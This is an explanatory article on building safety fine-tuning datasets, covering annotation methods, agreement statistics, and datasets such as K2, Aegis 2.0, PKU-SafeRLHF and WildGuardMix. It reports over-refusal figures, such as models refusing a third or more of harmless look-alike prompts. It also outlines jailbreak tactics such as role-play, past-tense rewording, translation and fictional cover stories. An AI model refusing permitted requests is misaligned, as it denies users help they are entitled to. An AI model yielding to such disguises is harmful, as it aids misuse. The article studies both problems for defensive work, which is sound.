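# Building Safety Fine-Tuning Datasets: Annotation Quality, Coverage of Threats and the Privacy of Users' Prompts

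## What a safety fine-tuning dataset contains

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of writing, from which it learns grammar, facts and some instructions that nobody should get on request. They then do safety fine-tuning, in which they take examples of harmful, borderline and harmless requests, pair each with the response they want, and adjust the model's parameters to bring its own responses closer to those. The collection of examples is a safety fine-tuning dataset. Annotators, who are people or increasingly other models, apply a safety policy to each example. The policy is the set of written rules on what counts as harmful.

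A large safety fine-tuning dataset can still have flaws. Annotators may mislabel a request whose purpose is disguised. The examples may cover fraud and bomb-making but leave out stalking. Some prompts come from real people's conversations, so training on them or publishing them may expose the people who typed them.

### One request, three kinds of example

Suppose someone types, "How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing?" This is a mild example of a harmful request, but a policy against helping people spy on each other would cover it. Developers can turn it into training data in three ways.

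The simplest kind of example is a demonstration, which is a prompt followed by an answer worth imitating. Here the answer might be a refusal to help anyone get into the phone, with a suggestion to talk to the flatmate about whatever is wrong. Practitioners call training on such examples supervised fine-tuning. Software splits the answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token in the demonstration. The loss is 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters to reduce the total loss. Usually only the answer's tokens count towards this total, so the prompt serves as context and the model isn't trained to write it.

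After training, the model is more likely to give this answer to this prompt and, with luck, similar answers to similar prompts. But the example doesn't show what made refusal right. It could have been the phrase "without her noticing" or the word "messages", and the model can learn which only by contrast with other examples.

A preference pair adds a second answer to the same prompt. The annotator marks the polite refusal as chosen and an answer that explains how to get into the flatmate's account as rejected. In one common method, developers train a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score *s*, and read the difference between two scores as a prediction about the annotator:

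P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. Training the scorer raises the score of the answer the annotator chose relative to the one they rejected. A further round of training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization does not use a separate scorer. It trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this training.

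With either method, the model learns an ordering of answers. An annotator can mark a curt refusal as worse than one that offers some help, which a single demonstration cannot express. But if both answers are harmful, one is still labelled "chosen". In some datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators therefore judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For a harmless prompt, the labels are reversed, so the helpful answer is chosen and the refusal is rejected.

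The same request can also go to a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the language model's inputs and outputs. Each of its training examples is a text with labels. The flatmate question gets a prompt label of "harmful". The polite refusal gets a response label of "harmless", and the answer with instructions gets "harmful". The guard model learns to give high probability to the right label, not to answer the request. WildGuard, an open guard model, also has a label for whether the response refuses. The distinction matters because, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) points out, a response that does not refuse has not necessarily complied. For example, it may ramble about phones without answering the question.

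### What went into K2

Real datasets mix several kinds of prompt. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such dataset in more detail than most developers provide. K2 is a 65-billion-parameter model from LLM360, a project that publishes its training data and code along with its models. K2's safety data consists of direct harmful requests, adversarial prompts, and harmless prompts that look harmful.

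In a direct request, the user openly asks for something harmful, as in the flatmate question. The K2 team started from a published list of 60 harm categories and extended it to more than 120, adding region-specific topics and cybersecurity. Six expert annotators wrote about 1,200 seed prompts to fit the list, then guided an outsourced team of 54 that produced another 50,000 with the help of language models. The K2 team also added nine open datasets, whose listed sizes total roughly 413,000 entries. That is about eight times what its own annotators wrote, though the count includes conversations that contain ordinary turns. Much of the potential coverage therefore depends on what earlier groups collected.

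Adversarial prompts combine a direct request with an attack tactic. Someone might ask the model to play an unscrupulous character and then ask that character the flatmate question, put the question in the past tense ("How did people read their flatmates' messages?"), or translate it into a language that is rare in the training data. All three are among K2's tactics, which number eight in the text and eleven in the accompanying table. The team also had GPT-4o-mini vary the wording so that K2 would not memorise the published templates.

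Counts in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) suggest that a model that refuses plain harmful questions still needs adversarial prompts in its fine-tuning data. Qwen2-70B, an open model from Alibaba, gave harmful output on none of 10 plain prompts but on 461 of 750 adversarial ones, or 61.5%. Ten prompts is a very small sample, and a model with a true failure rate of 10% would pass all ten about a third of the time. Still, a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

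The remaining component consists of harmless prompts that look harmful. "How can I read a message without the sender noticing?" shares most of its words with the flatmate question, but the answer is to switch off read receipts. K2's annotators wrote such prompts by keeping the keywords or structure of a risky prompt and changing its intent, as in their example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a program. Not every seed prompt could be adapted this way, and the team ended up with 33,893 of these prompts.

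One of OpenAI's GPT models wrote the answers. For each prompt, the team gave it a long safety instruction, the type of risk, and a label marking the prompt as a direct attack, an adversarial attack or a harmless look-alike. The model declined or helped based on this information, so a mislabelled look-alike could well have produced an example of the wrong behaviour.

After training, the average share of safe responses across 17 test sets rose from 51.50% to 77.48%. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, it rose from 20.5% to 63.5%. These scores don't show how much the look-alikes contributed. Only one test set consisted of safe prompts, 100 questions about physical safety, and K2 already scored 96% on it before the training (97% after). That score also measured the share of safe responses, so a needless refusal would presumably pass.

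### Where the prompts come from

K2's prompts come from hired red-teamers, language models and real users, and most safety datasets draw on some mixture of these sources. Red-teamers are people whom a developer pays to think up misuse; for K2, six experts and 54 outsourced annotators did this work. Prompts written by language models are called synthetic prompts. ToxicChat, one of the open datasets in K2's mix, has 10,166 entries with real users' inputs and models' replies.

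Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, rate human red-teaming as the best in quality but slow and expensive, especially across many languages, while models often refuse to write or even translate harmful prompts because of their own safety training. They got round the refusals by removing the harmful phrases, translating the harmless template that remained, and filling in the gaps again. For example, "How can I read ⟨text⟩ without ⟨person⟩ noticing?" can be filled with "my flatmate's messages" to make a harmful prompt, or with "my own notes" and "the audience" to make a harmless one. This method turned 2,500 seed prompts into 1.8 million in 44 languages, though all of them derive from the same 2,500 ideas.

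Users' prompts show what people actually ask, including things that no red-teamer would invent, but they also contain personal details such as names, employers and illnesses.

### Two ways to be wrong

A model can err by helping with a harmful prompt or by refusing a harmless one. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully. The false refusal rate, which some papers call over-refusal, is the share of harmless test prompts that it refuses. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a false refusal by the small open model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which said it couldn't help when asked "How can I smash my exam next week?"

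The counts in the table are invented to show what happens when a developer looks at only one rate. Each model receives 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

| Invented model | Harmful prompts answered harmfully | Harmless prompts refused | Attack success rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 120 | 4 | 60% | 2% |
| Trained on harmful prompts only | 4 | 130 | 2% | 65% |
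| Trained on harmful and harmless prompts | 14 | 16 | 7% | 8% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 200 | 0% | 100% |

By attack success rate the winner is the model that refuses everything, and the dataset without harmless prompts comes second. By false refusal rate the winner is the model with no safety training. (The 65% does not mean that two in three ordinary users meet a refusal. Test-makers usually pick harmless prompts for their resemblance to harmful ones.)

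GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, comes close to the second row. Neuwinger and colleagues tested it on two sets of harmful prompts, in English, in translation and with local references, and the attack success rate never rose above 0.5%. It also refused 31.8% of the matching harmless prompts in one set and 45.1% in the other. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT gave harmful answers to 6.5% of the harmful English prompts in the first set, where GPT-OSS-20B gave none, but it refused only 3.2% of the harmless ones.

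The later K2 models show the same pattern within one family. For the safety data in *K2-V2* (2025), the LLM360 team describes harmful seed questions and jailbreak variants of them, but mentions no harmless look-alikes. The model's overall safety score was 86.41%, but it scored only 0.11 out of 1 on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench supplied only about 200 of the 14,700 test prompts, so the low score had little effect on the overall one. The missing look-alikes may well be the cause of the low score, but the team did not train a version with them for comparison. With the next model, *K2-Horizon* (2026), the score for avoiding over-refusal rose from 0.637 to 0.800 on a wider group of tests, while the score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 0.967 to 0.918. K2-Horizon still refused about half of the hard harmless prompts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation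 of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) calls both kinds of error, answering harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, common in language models even after substantial safety training.

Developers who must pick one model often want a single number to compare. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) chose between models by the harmonic mean of a score on harmful requests and a score on harmless look-alikes, which stays low if either score is low. In the invented table, the model that refuses everything gets 50% on an ordinary average of harmful prompts resisted and harmless prompts answered, but its harmonic mean is zero. The harmonic mean is 52% for the model trained on harmful prompts alone and 92% for the one trained on both sorts of prompt. The formula fixes how much helping a stalker counts against refusing a student, and a developer may reasonably want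 a different weighting.

Both rates also depend on how each response is judged. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" takes little compute, but *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that it undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that varies with the model's style. That paper used a language model as judge, on 420 harmful and 350 harmless prompts. The prompt labels also need checking. Safety experts who reviewed samples of Neuwinger and colleagues' data agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of GPT-OSS-20B's apparent false refusals may have been defensible.

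### Three criteria

Liu, Zhou and colleagues list three requirements for a safety fine-tuning dataset in an appendix. Annotations must be of high quality, so that the model behaves reliably under adversarial prompting. The data must be diverse, so that it covers a broad range of misuse and the model does not overfit to narrow threat models. A threat model is an assumption about who misuses a model, for what purpose and by what means; a model overfits to it when it handles the misuse in its training examples and little else. Developers must also strictly protect privacy, because safety prompts may contain sensitive material or text from users.

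The appendix covers this in a few sentences, then describes the datasets used. The three criteria sound sensible, but the experiments study the repetitive wording of refusals and do not test them. Each criterion needs its own evidence. Testing annotation quality requires training the same model on cleaner and noisier labels and attacking both versions. Testing diversity requires leaving out a harm category or an attack tactic and checking whether the model can still handle it. Privacy is an obligation to the people behind the prompts, and it calls for evidence about what their prompts reveal, whether a trained model can leak them, and which protections work. The appendix also does not address what to do when the criteria conflict. For example, a filter that removes rare prompts because they could identify someone may remove the only example of a rare threat.

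## How harm labels are assigned and checked

Labelling begins with the safety policy. A rule such as "Do not help people spy on each other" covers the flatmate question, but it does not make clear how to label a request from a parent who wants to read a nine-year-old's messages. A usable policy defines each harm category, sets out what falls inside and outside it, and works through cases that are easy to get wrong. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes such a policy for the dataset of the same name, which NVIDIA built to train guard models. For every category, the policy includes a long list of harmless texts that annotators might mistake for harmful ones.

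Next, developers train the annotators and test the policy. In *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) tested their guidelines over several rounds to settle edge cases before three trained annotators labelled 3,000 model responses. Annotators work separately, and each item commonly gets at least three labels, so that one person's mistake doesn't decide the outcome. The developer combines the labels, most often by majority vote. Finally, a senior annotator or researcher adjudicates the items with conflicting labels and checks a sample of the rest.

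The developer first has to decide whether annotators should apply rules or give their own opinions. Vidgen and colleagues chose rules, an approach they call the prescriptive paradigm, in which annotators followed the guidelines even where their own beliefs differed. Suppose an annotator finds hunting repugnant but the policy allows questions about it. Under the prescriptive approach she should mark such a question harmless, but if the task is to give her opinion, she can mark it harmful. Disagreement under the prescriptive approach means that somebody made a mistake or that the policy is unclear, while in an opinion task it may be what the researcher wants to measure.

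Labeling instructions can mix set criteria with annotators' personal reactions. Annotators for Aegis 2.0 had to follow the requirements of each category, but their list of cues also included the question "does the text make you feel uncomfortable". Two people can follow that instruction faithfully and still choose different labels because the same text may affect them differently.

### Measuring agreement

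Raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label, can be high even when the annotators rarely agree on which items are harmful. Suppose two annotators review the same 1,000 items and each mark 50 as harmful, but only 20 items appear on both lists. They agree on those 20 and on the 920 that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 94%. But they agree on only a quarter of the 80 items that at least one of them marked as harmful.

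Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator kept the same label totals but assigned the labels at random. In the example, each annotator marks 5% of items harmful. By chance, they would agree on "harmful" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of items and on "harmless" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so p_e is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

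Randolph's kappa uses the same formula but sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible labels. With two labels, p_e is 0.5, and the same annotators get a kappa of (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88. Two other invented pairs of annotators illustrate where the statistics differ.

| Invented pair, 1,000 items | Both mark harmful | Only one does | Neither does | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Randolph's kappa | Agreement on items either marked |
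|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is rare | 20 | 60 | 920 | 94% | 0.37 | 0.88 | 25% |
| Each marks half the items harmful | 470 | 60 | 470 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 89% |
| One marks 50, the other marks none | 0 | 50 | 950 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0% |

In the last row, the second annotator could have clicked "harmless" 1,000 times without reading anything. That pair still has higher raw agreement and a higher Randolph's kappa than the two annotators who did the work, but its Cohen's kappa is zero.

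There is a case for Randolph's version of kappa because Cohen's depends on how common harm is in the sample. Equally careful annotators can get a lower Cohen's kappa on a dataset with less harm, which makes datasets hard to compare. But when harm is rare, nearly all the agreement comes from ordinary requests that nobody would argue about, while the harmful examples are the ones that teach a model what to refuse. A developer who reports 94% agreement, or a Randolph's kappa of 0.88, for a sample of everyday conversations could have a set of harmful examples in which three out of four rest on one person's judgement. The best remedy is to also report agreement on the items that at least one annotator marked as harmful, or simply the counts.

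In Vidgen and colleagues' study, all three annotators agreed on 2,750 of the 3,000 responses. That is about 94% agreement between any two of them, the same as in the invented example. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.83, compared with a kappa of 0.37 in the example, mainly because about 20% of the study's responses were unsafe, compared with 5% in the example.

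### Why annotators disagree

A developer can't tell from a low kappa what to fix. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) separates three causes of disagreement. The first is execution error, where annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, and the remedy is better training and quality control. The second is an ambiguous policy. For example, a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a teacher may quote a slur to explain it, and more training won't help until someone rewrites the rule. The third is a difference in values, where annotators understand the rule but still disagree about what is harmful. In that case, the developer has to decide deliberately whose views the dataset should represent.

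Identifying which cause applies is harder. Asking annotators to explain every label is slow, and the reasons people give often aren't their real ones. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels alone, using "annotator policy models".

The researchers first used GPT-4o to list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a large public dataset of prompts and responses with human safety labels. They removed near-duplicates and merged related entries (bullets and gunpowder became "ammunition"), which left 483 concepts. Software then marks which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average, without judging whether they are harmful. Finally, a simple model learns which concepts go with one annotator's "unsafe" labels. In one version, the model is a list of rules, each a combination of concepts, and a text counts as unsafe if it matches any rule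 and safe otherwise. For the flatmate question, a rule might be "secret access to messages AND model gives instructions".

Because all annotators share the same concepts, the researchers could compare two annotators by comparing their lists of rules. They tested this on a case where they already knew how the annotators differed, telling GPT-4o to label texts once as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and once as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The rules unique to Alice all concerned drugs, and the rules unique to Bob all concerned weapons.

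The match is looser for ordinary labelling by single language models. The policy models predicted 71% to 83% of labels correctly on part of BeaverTails, so the "over 80%" in the paper's abstract describes the better cases. The rule lists caught only 47% to 78% of the texts that the annotator had called unsafe, so a rule's absence from an annotator's list is weak evidence that the annotator doesn't apply it.

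The DICES-350 dataset contains 350 conversations between a chatbot and users who try to provoke it. Each of 123 annotators judged the chatbot's response in every conversation, giving 43,050 ratings in all, and safety experts supplied reference labels. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a rule list to each annotator's ratings and compared it with one fitted to the experts' labels.

Some annotators made an execution error by marking a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot answered well. Others marked a response unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called both kinds of response safe, but the policy didn't clearly say so, and the annotators had some reason for their labels, since a follow-up question can encourage the user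 to continue.

Judgements also differed between groups. When a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly steered the conversation to Mount Everest, Millennials tended to call the response unsafe and older annotators were more likely to accept it. Annotators with a college education objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, while those with less schooling considered it safe. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that identity caused these judgements. With only 350 conversations, a rule that separates two groups may also rest on a handful of examples, so these findings justify a closer look but not conclusions about generations.

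Disagreement caused by an ambiguous policy is also hard to separate from disagreement caused by a difference in values. A developer who adds the sentence "changing the subject is a safe response" makes the policy clearer, but also sides with one group of annotators against another.

### Language models as annotators

Replacing people with language models makes labelling cheaper but doesn't eliminate disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses from BeaverTails: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small Qwen models. Any two of them gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the items, even when both came from the same developer. The items appear to come only from the category for drugs, weapons and banned substances, so the range may not hold for other kinds of harm. Citing earlier findings that people disagree more than models on safety tasks, the researchers extrapolate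 that a new group of human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 of BeaverTails' labels, but nobody relabelled the data to check this.

Accuracy figures for model annotators should be read as carefully as agreement figures. Vidgen and colleagues compared automatic safety filters with their annotators' majority labels, and the best filter, a prompt to GPT-4, matched 89% of them. Google's Perspective API, an older tool for scoring toxic text, matched 72%. But about 80% of the responses were safe, so a filter that labelled every response safe would have scored about 80%. These results are from 2023 and today's models may well do better, but their accuracy should also be compared with the share of responses that are safe.

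Developers often combine people and models. Aegis 2.0 and PKU-SafeRLHF do this differently, and both papers describe their procedures in enough detail to follow a label from start to finish.

### Aegis 2.0: people first, models second

Aegis 2.0 has 34,248 items, about half of them prompts alone and half prompts with a response. Twelve annotators in the United States, eight with a background in creative writing and four in engineering, gave each item at least three labels without seeing one another's work. They could choose "Safe", any of a list of harm categories, or "Needs Caution" when there was too little context to decide. If no category fitted, they chose "Other" and described the harm in their own words. The team later used these descriptions to add nine categories, including malware and fraud.

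Two or three times a week, the project's leads reviewed 15 out of every 100 items that three annotators had finished and sent back corrections with a short explanation. Annotators had at least one full working day between batches to correct their own labels, and group training every two weeks covered the most common mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues report about 74% agreement after these checks. That would be respectable if it counts how often annotators chose the same category from a list of more than 20, but it could be little better than chance if it counts only the choice between safe and unsafe.

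To keep the work manageable, the annotators labelled each conversation as a whole. A guard model needs separate labels for the prompt and the response, so the team split the labels afterwards. If the majority of annotators called a conversation safe, the team labelled both parts safe. If the majority called it unsafe, the team labelled the prompt unsafe, and a "jury" of three language models voted on whether the response was unsafe as well.

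When the team copied each conversation's label to the response instead of using the jury, the resulting guard model's F1 score on responses fell from about 0.75 to 0.51 on WildGuard's test set and from about 0.79 to 0.52 on XSTest. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the model flags). A copied label marks a response unsafe even when it refuses a harmful request. Some of the DICES annotators made much the same mistake, but here the format of the data caused it.

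The rule labels a prompt unsafe even when only the response makes the conversation unsafe, and the jury doesn't correct this. For example, if someone asks how to get on better with a flatmate and the model suggests reading her diary, the question is labelled unsafe too. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a prompt that draws out an unsafe response should count as unsafe. That makes sense for adversarial prompts, but it can also label harmless questions unsafe, and a guard model trained on those labels may block similar questions.

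Developers must convert "Needs Caution" labels to safe or unsafe before training a guard model. The team counted them as safe in all its experiments and left the stricter option, counting them as unsafe, for later. Because the original label stays in the dataset, a gaming company and a bank could treat it differently when training guard models on the same annotations.

### PKU-SafeRLHF: a model's opinion on the screen

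*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used a language model at a much earlier stage. The dataset, from Peking University, has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 prompt-response pairs. Language models wrote more than three-quarters of the prompts, using examples and rules for each type of harm, and small Llama-based models wrote the responses.

The 28 annotators judged each pair against 19 harm categories, from insults to human trafficking. A pair counts as safe only if it is harmless in all 19, and a dangerous question with a safe answer counts as a safe pair. Unsafe pairs also get one of three severity levels. Minor harm is slight and people can deal with it themselves; moderate harm calls for the authorities or professionals; severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. The severity scale adds borderline cases, such as instructions for reading a flatmate's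 messages, which would presumably be a minor or moderate privacy violation depending on what the messages contain. A classifier trained on the data got an F1 score of 0.81 for moderate harm but only 0.49 for minor harm.

Annotators then ranked pairs of responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness, even when both were unsafe at the same level. In one published example, both responses explain how to steal classified information from a government database, yet one is still labeled less harmful.

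Annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels and reasoning for each pair, because the team had found in earlier work that people's labels varied a good deal even after extensive training. The team also used GPT-4 for the first check, which covered 20% of each batch, and sent a batch back for relabeling if fewer than 80% passed. A human quality team then sampled 10% and required 85% to pass, and researchers checked a final 5% to 10% against a similar standard.

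Ji and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, the annotators agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time, and GPT-4 and the annotators agreed with each other 82.3% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 was as good an annotator as the people were. But if the annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions when they chose labels, some of their agreement with it may be deference, and GPT-4 is unlikely to catch its own mistakes when it checks those labels. The later human checks are in principle independent of GPT-4's suggestions, but they cover only a small part of the data. A cleaner test would be to hide the suggestions for a random share of items and compare the labels.

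### Annotators who contradict themselves

Comparing annotators assumes that each has a settled judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, drawing on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

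An annotator's harm rating can also change when a prompt is reworded. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues selected three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of comparisons an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rephrased version. Gaps this large occurred in 24% of comparisons for the reactor pair and 22% for a pair about finding software vulnerabilities, but only 5% for a harmless pair about bank executives. Three pairs, judged equivalent by one researcher, are limited evidence, but the pattern is a concern for safety data, where technical wording is common.

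The researchers then tested whether inconsistent raters change the final label. They grouped PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the spread of each person's ratings within a theme with the spread of a random selection of that person's ratings. Raters who were less consistent by this measure gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. According to the paper, removing them "flips majority harm classifications for 18.6% of prompts" when only a few raters judge each prompt.

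The 18.6% figure is in the paper's main text, but the appendix describes the result differently. In simulated groups of five raters, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when only consistent raters took part and for 11 when only inconsistent raters did. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and the combined count of 28 is 18.6% of about 150. If the percentage combines both counts, removing the inconsistent raters changed closer to 11% of the labels (17 of about 150).

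The measure of consistency is also open to doubt, because a theme such as privacy can include both trivial and seriously harmful requests. A rater who gives 10 to a question about a colleague's birthday and 95 to a stalking plan is telling the two apart, but this method may count her as inconsistent because her ratings vary widely. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of raters affects the labels, but not that the "consistent" group's labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a trained model.

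Showing annotators some items twice directly checks whether they label consistently. One study suggests repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. In its example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. Repetition catches annotators who answer at random, but not those who misread the policy in the same way every time. The study also found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well, so a developer can't avoid the problem by hiring people with certain traits.

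### Majority vote or the full spread

When an item has several labels, a developer can keep the majority label or all of them. Many safety datasets, including the one by Vidgen and colleagues, use the majority label. If three annotators each label 90% of items correctly and make mistakes independently, the majority label is correct 97.2% of the time. A demonstration also has to show one particular response, so someone must decide whether the model should refuse.

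Majority voting, however, is worse than a single annotator at catching harm that most people miss. If each annotator has a 40% chance of recognising a well-disguised harmful request, a majority of three recognises it only 35% of the time. Marking an item harmful whenever any of the three does so would raise this to 78%. But if each annotator also wrongly marks 5% of harmless items, that rule would mislabel 14% of them, compared with less than 1% under majority vote. A developer who switches to that rule would miss less harm, but the trained model would refuse more harmless requests.

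Majority vote also hides who disagreed. In the DICES data, most demographic groups had rules that picked out conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding such rules from underrepresented groups to the majority's policy model. Because these rules can only label more texts unsafe, adding them does not help people who think the majority already marks too much as harmful.

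Keeping the spread of labels avoids some of this. If three of five annotators mark the flatmate question harmful, a guard model can be trained towards a probability of 0.6 instead of 1, so that its output partly reflects how contested a request is. The objection from Ghafouri and colleagues' work is that a three-to-two split may come from annotators who clicked without a view, and a model trained on it would learn noise as if it were moral disagreement. Five labels are also too few to distinguish reliably between a request that 60% of annotators would mark harmful and one that 80% would.

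For tasks with a written policy, the majority label is the reasonable default for training, provided that someone first reviews the items annotators disagreed on and separates misreadings from gaps in the policy. Opinion tasks are meant to capture how annotators' views vary, and reducing their answers to one label discards that information. In both cases it makes sense to store every individual label, because the developer has already paid for them and cannot recover them from the majority label alone.

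## Labelling requests that disguise their purpose

The wording of a plain request reveals its purpose, as when someone asks how to read a flatmate's messages without her noticing. An adversarial prompt disguises that purpose. The same person might claim to be writing a novel about a jealous tenant, ask the model to play a private detective, or present the question as part of a course on digital privacy. The annotator then has to work out whether the story is the point of the request or a disguise, and the text may not be enough to tell, because some people really are writing such a novel.

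A clear safety policy such as "Do not help people spy on each other" helps an annotator label a request once she knows what the user wants, but it doesn't help her find that out. If she believes every user's explanation, disguised harmful requests enter the dataset labelled as harmless, and if she believes none of them, the model learns to refuse legitimate requests, such as those from novelists researching a plot.

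An annotator also can't assume that a disguised request is harmful. In WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the guard model WildGuard, about half of the adversarial training prompts are harmless requests that the developers disguised with the same tactics as the harmful ones. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *WildGuard* that existing guard models performed poorly on this mixture. Meta's Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 0.86 on plain prompts and 0.46 on adversarial ones, while GPT-4 fell from 0.93 to 0.82. People found the test prompts hard too. Three annotators judged whether each was harmful, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.55, though that figure covers plain and adversarial prompts together.

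### How WildGuardMix got its labels

Most of the training labels in WildGuardMix were first assigned according to what a model was asked to write. GPT-4 wrote plain prompts that were meant to be harmful or harmless, and a language model then rewrote many of them using two to seven tactics collected from real conversations. A harmful request was supposed to stay harmful after the rewrite. GPT-4 also labelled the generated items, and the team recategorised those that did not match their intended label. When human annotators checked a sample of 500 items, their majority label for prompt harm matched GPT-4's on 92%.

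The rewriting is a likely source of errors. Several layers of fiction can remove most of the harm from a harmful request, or add something objectionable to a harmless one. GPT-4 should catch some of these changes, but it is weakest on adversarial prompts. For 1,888 prompts from real conversations, the labels came from OpenAI's moderation tool, which is built to detect toxic text and scored an F1 of only 0.12 for prompt harm on WildGuard's test set.

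*PolyGuard* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to relabel the English part of WildGuardMix using only models. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o labelled the items, and a larger Llama model settled conflicts, taking the original labels into account. The combined labels leaned towards catching as much harm as possible. But models that all mislabel a request because of its cover story can't correct one another, so this was no substitute for human readers.

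### AIMS: people read the hard cases again

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) used human annotators to label part of WildGuardMix. They chose difficult prompts for their dataset, AIMS (Annotated Intents for Model Safety). To find them, they trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training data, ran them on the rest, and kept prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Of these, 70.1% were adversarial, compared with a little under half of the WildGuardMix training set.

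Six university students with some training in language processing annotated the prompts. They saw each prompt without its original label and first wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to obtain. Under the guidelines, they had to rely on the text, avoid guessing at deeper motives, and leave out the disguise. For the novelist's version of the flatmate question, a suitable sentence might be "Get instructions for secretly reading someone's messages". The annotators then chose one of four labels: completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. The median time per prompt was 57 seconds.

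The students produced 1,946 annotations. The researchers removed 222, mostly because an annotator had flagged the prompt as nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous. This left 1,724 annotations on 1,275 prompts. For training and comparison, the researchers merged the four labels into two, safe and harmful. On the 225 prompts with more than one annotator, Cohen's kappa for the merged labels was 0.55.

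The new labels matched the original ones on 72.5% of prompts. Another 15.2% went from safe to harmful, and 12.3% went from harmful to safe. The rate of safe-to-harmful changes was 18.7% for adversarial prompts and 7.0% for plain ones. The paper's appendix describes these two figures as shares of the prompts originally marked safe, but the arithmetic fits only if they are shares of *all* adversarial and *all* plain prompts in the sample. Weighting them by each type's share of the sample gives (0.701 × 18.7) + (0.299 × 7.0) = 15.2, the overall figure. The rate among prompts originally marked safe must therefore be higher. If half of the adversarial prompts were originally marked safe, annotators changed about 37% of those labels to harmful.

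These prompts were selected because classifiers trained on WildGuardMix's own labels had trouble classifying them. Wrong labels can cause that trouble, so labelling errors are probably more common among these prompts than in WildGuardMix as a whole. These results therefore don't give an error rate for the full dataset.

The new labels are also uncertain. Most of the prompts (1,050 of 1,275) had only one annotator each, so no majority vote could correct a mistake. The researchers also divided the probability range into six bands and gave each student annotator a different one, so one strict annotator could have shifted the labels for a whole band. Some labels look debatable, such as one that marked a request for an insult about a hairy back as completely harmful.

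A rough calculation helps separate errors in the old labels from errors in the new ones. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means that two annotators agreed on roughly 78% of prompts. If every prompt also has a correct label and mistakes are independent, about 13% of the new labels are wrong. About 20% of the original labels in this sample would then have to be wrong to produce the 72.5% match between old and new, which is less than the 27.5% that changed. If the students shared a bias, such as distrusting every story, the estimate overstates their accuracy.

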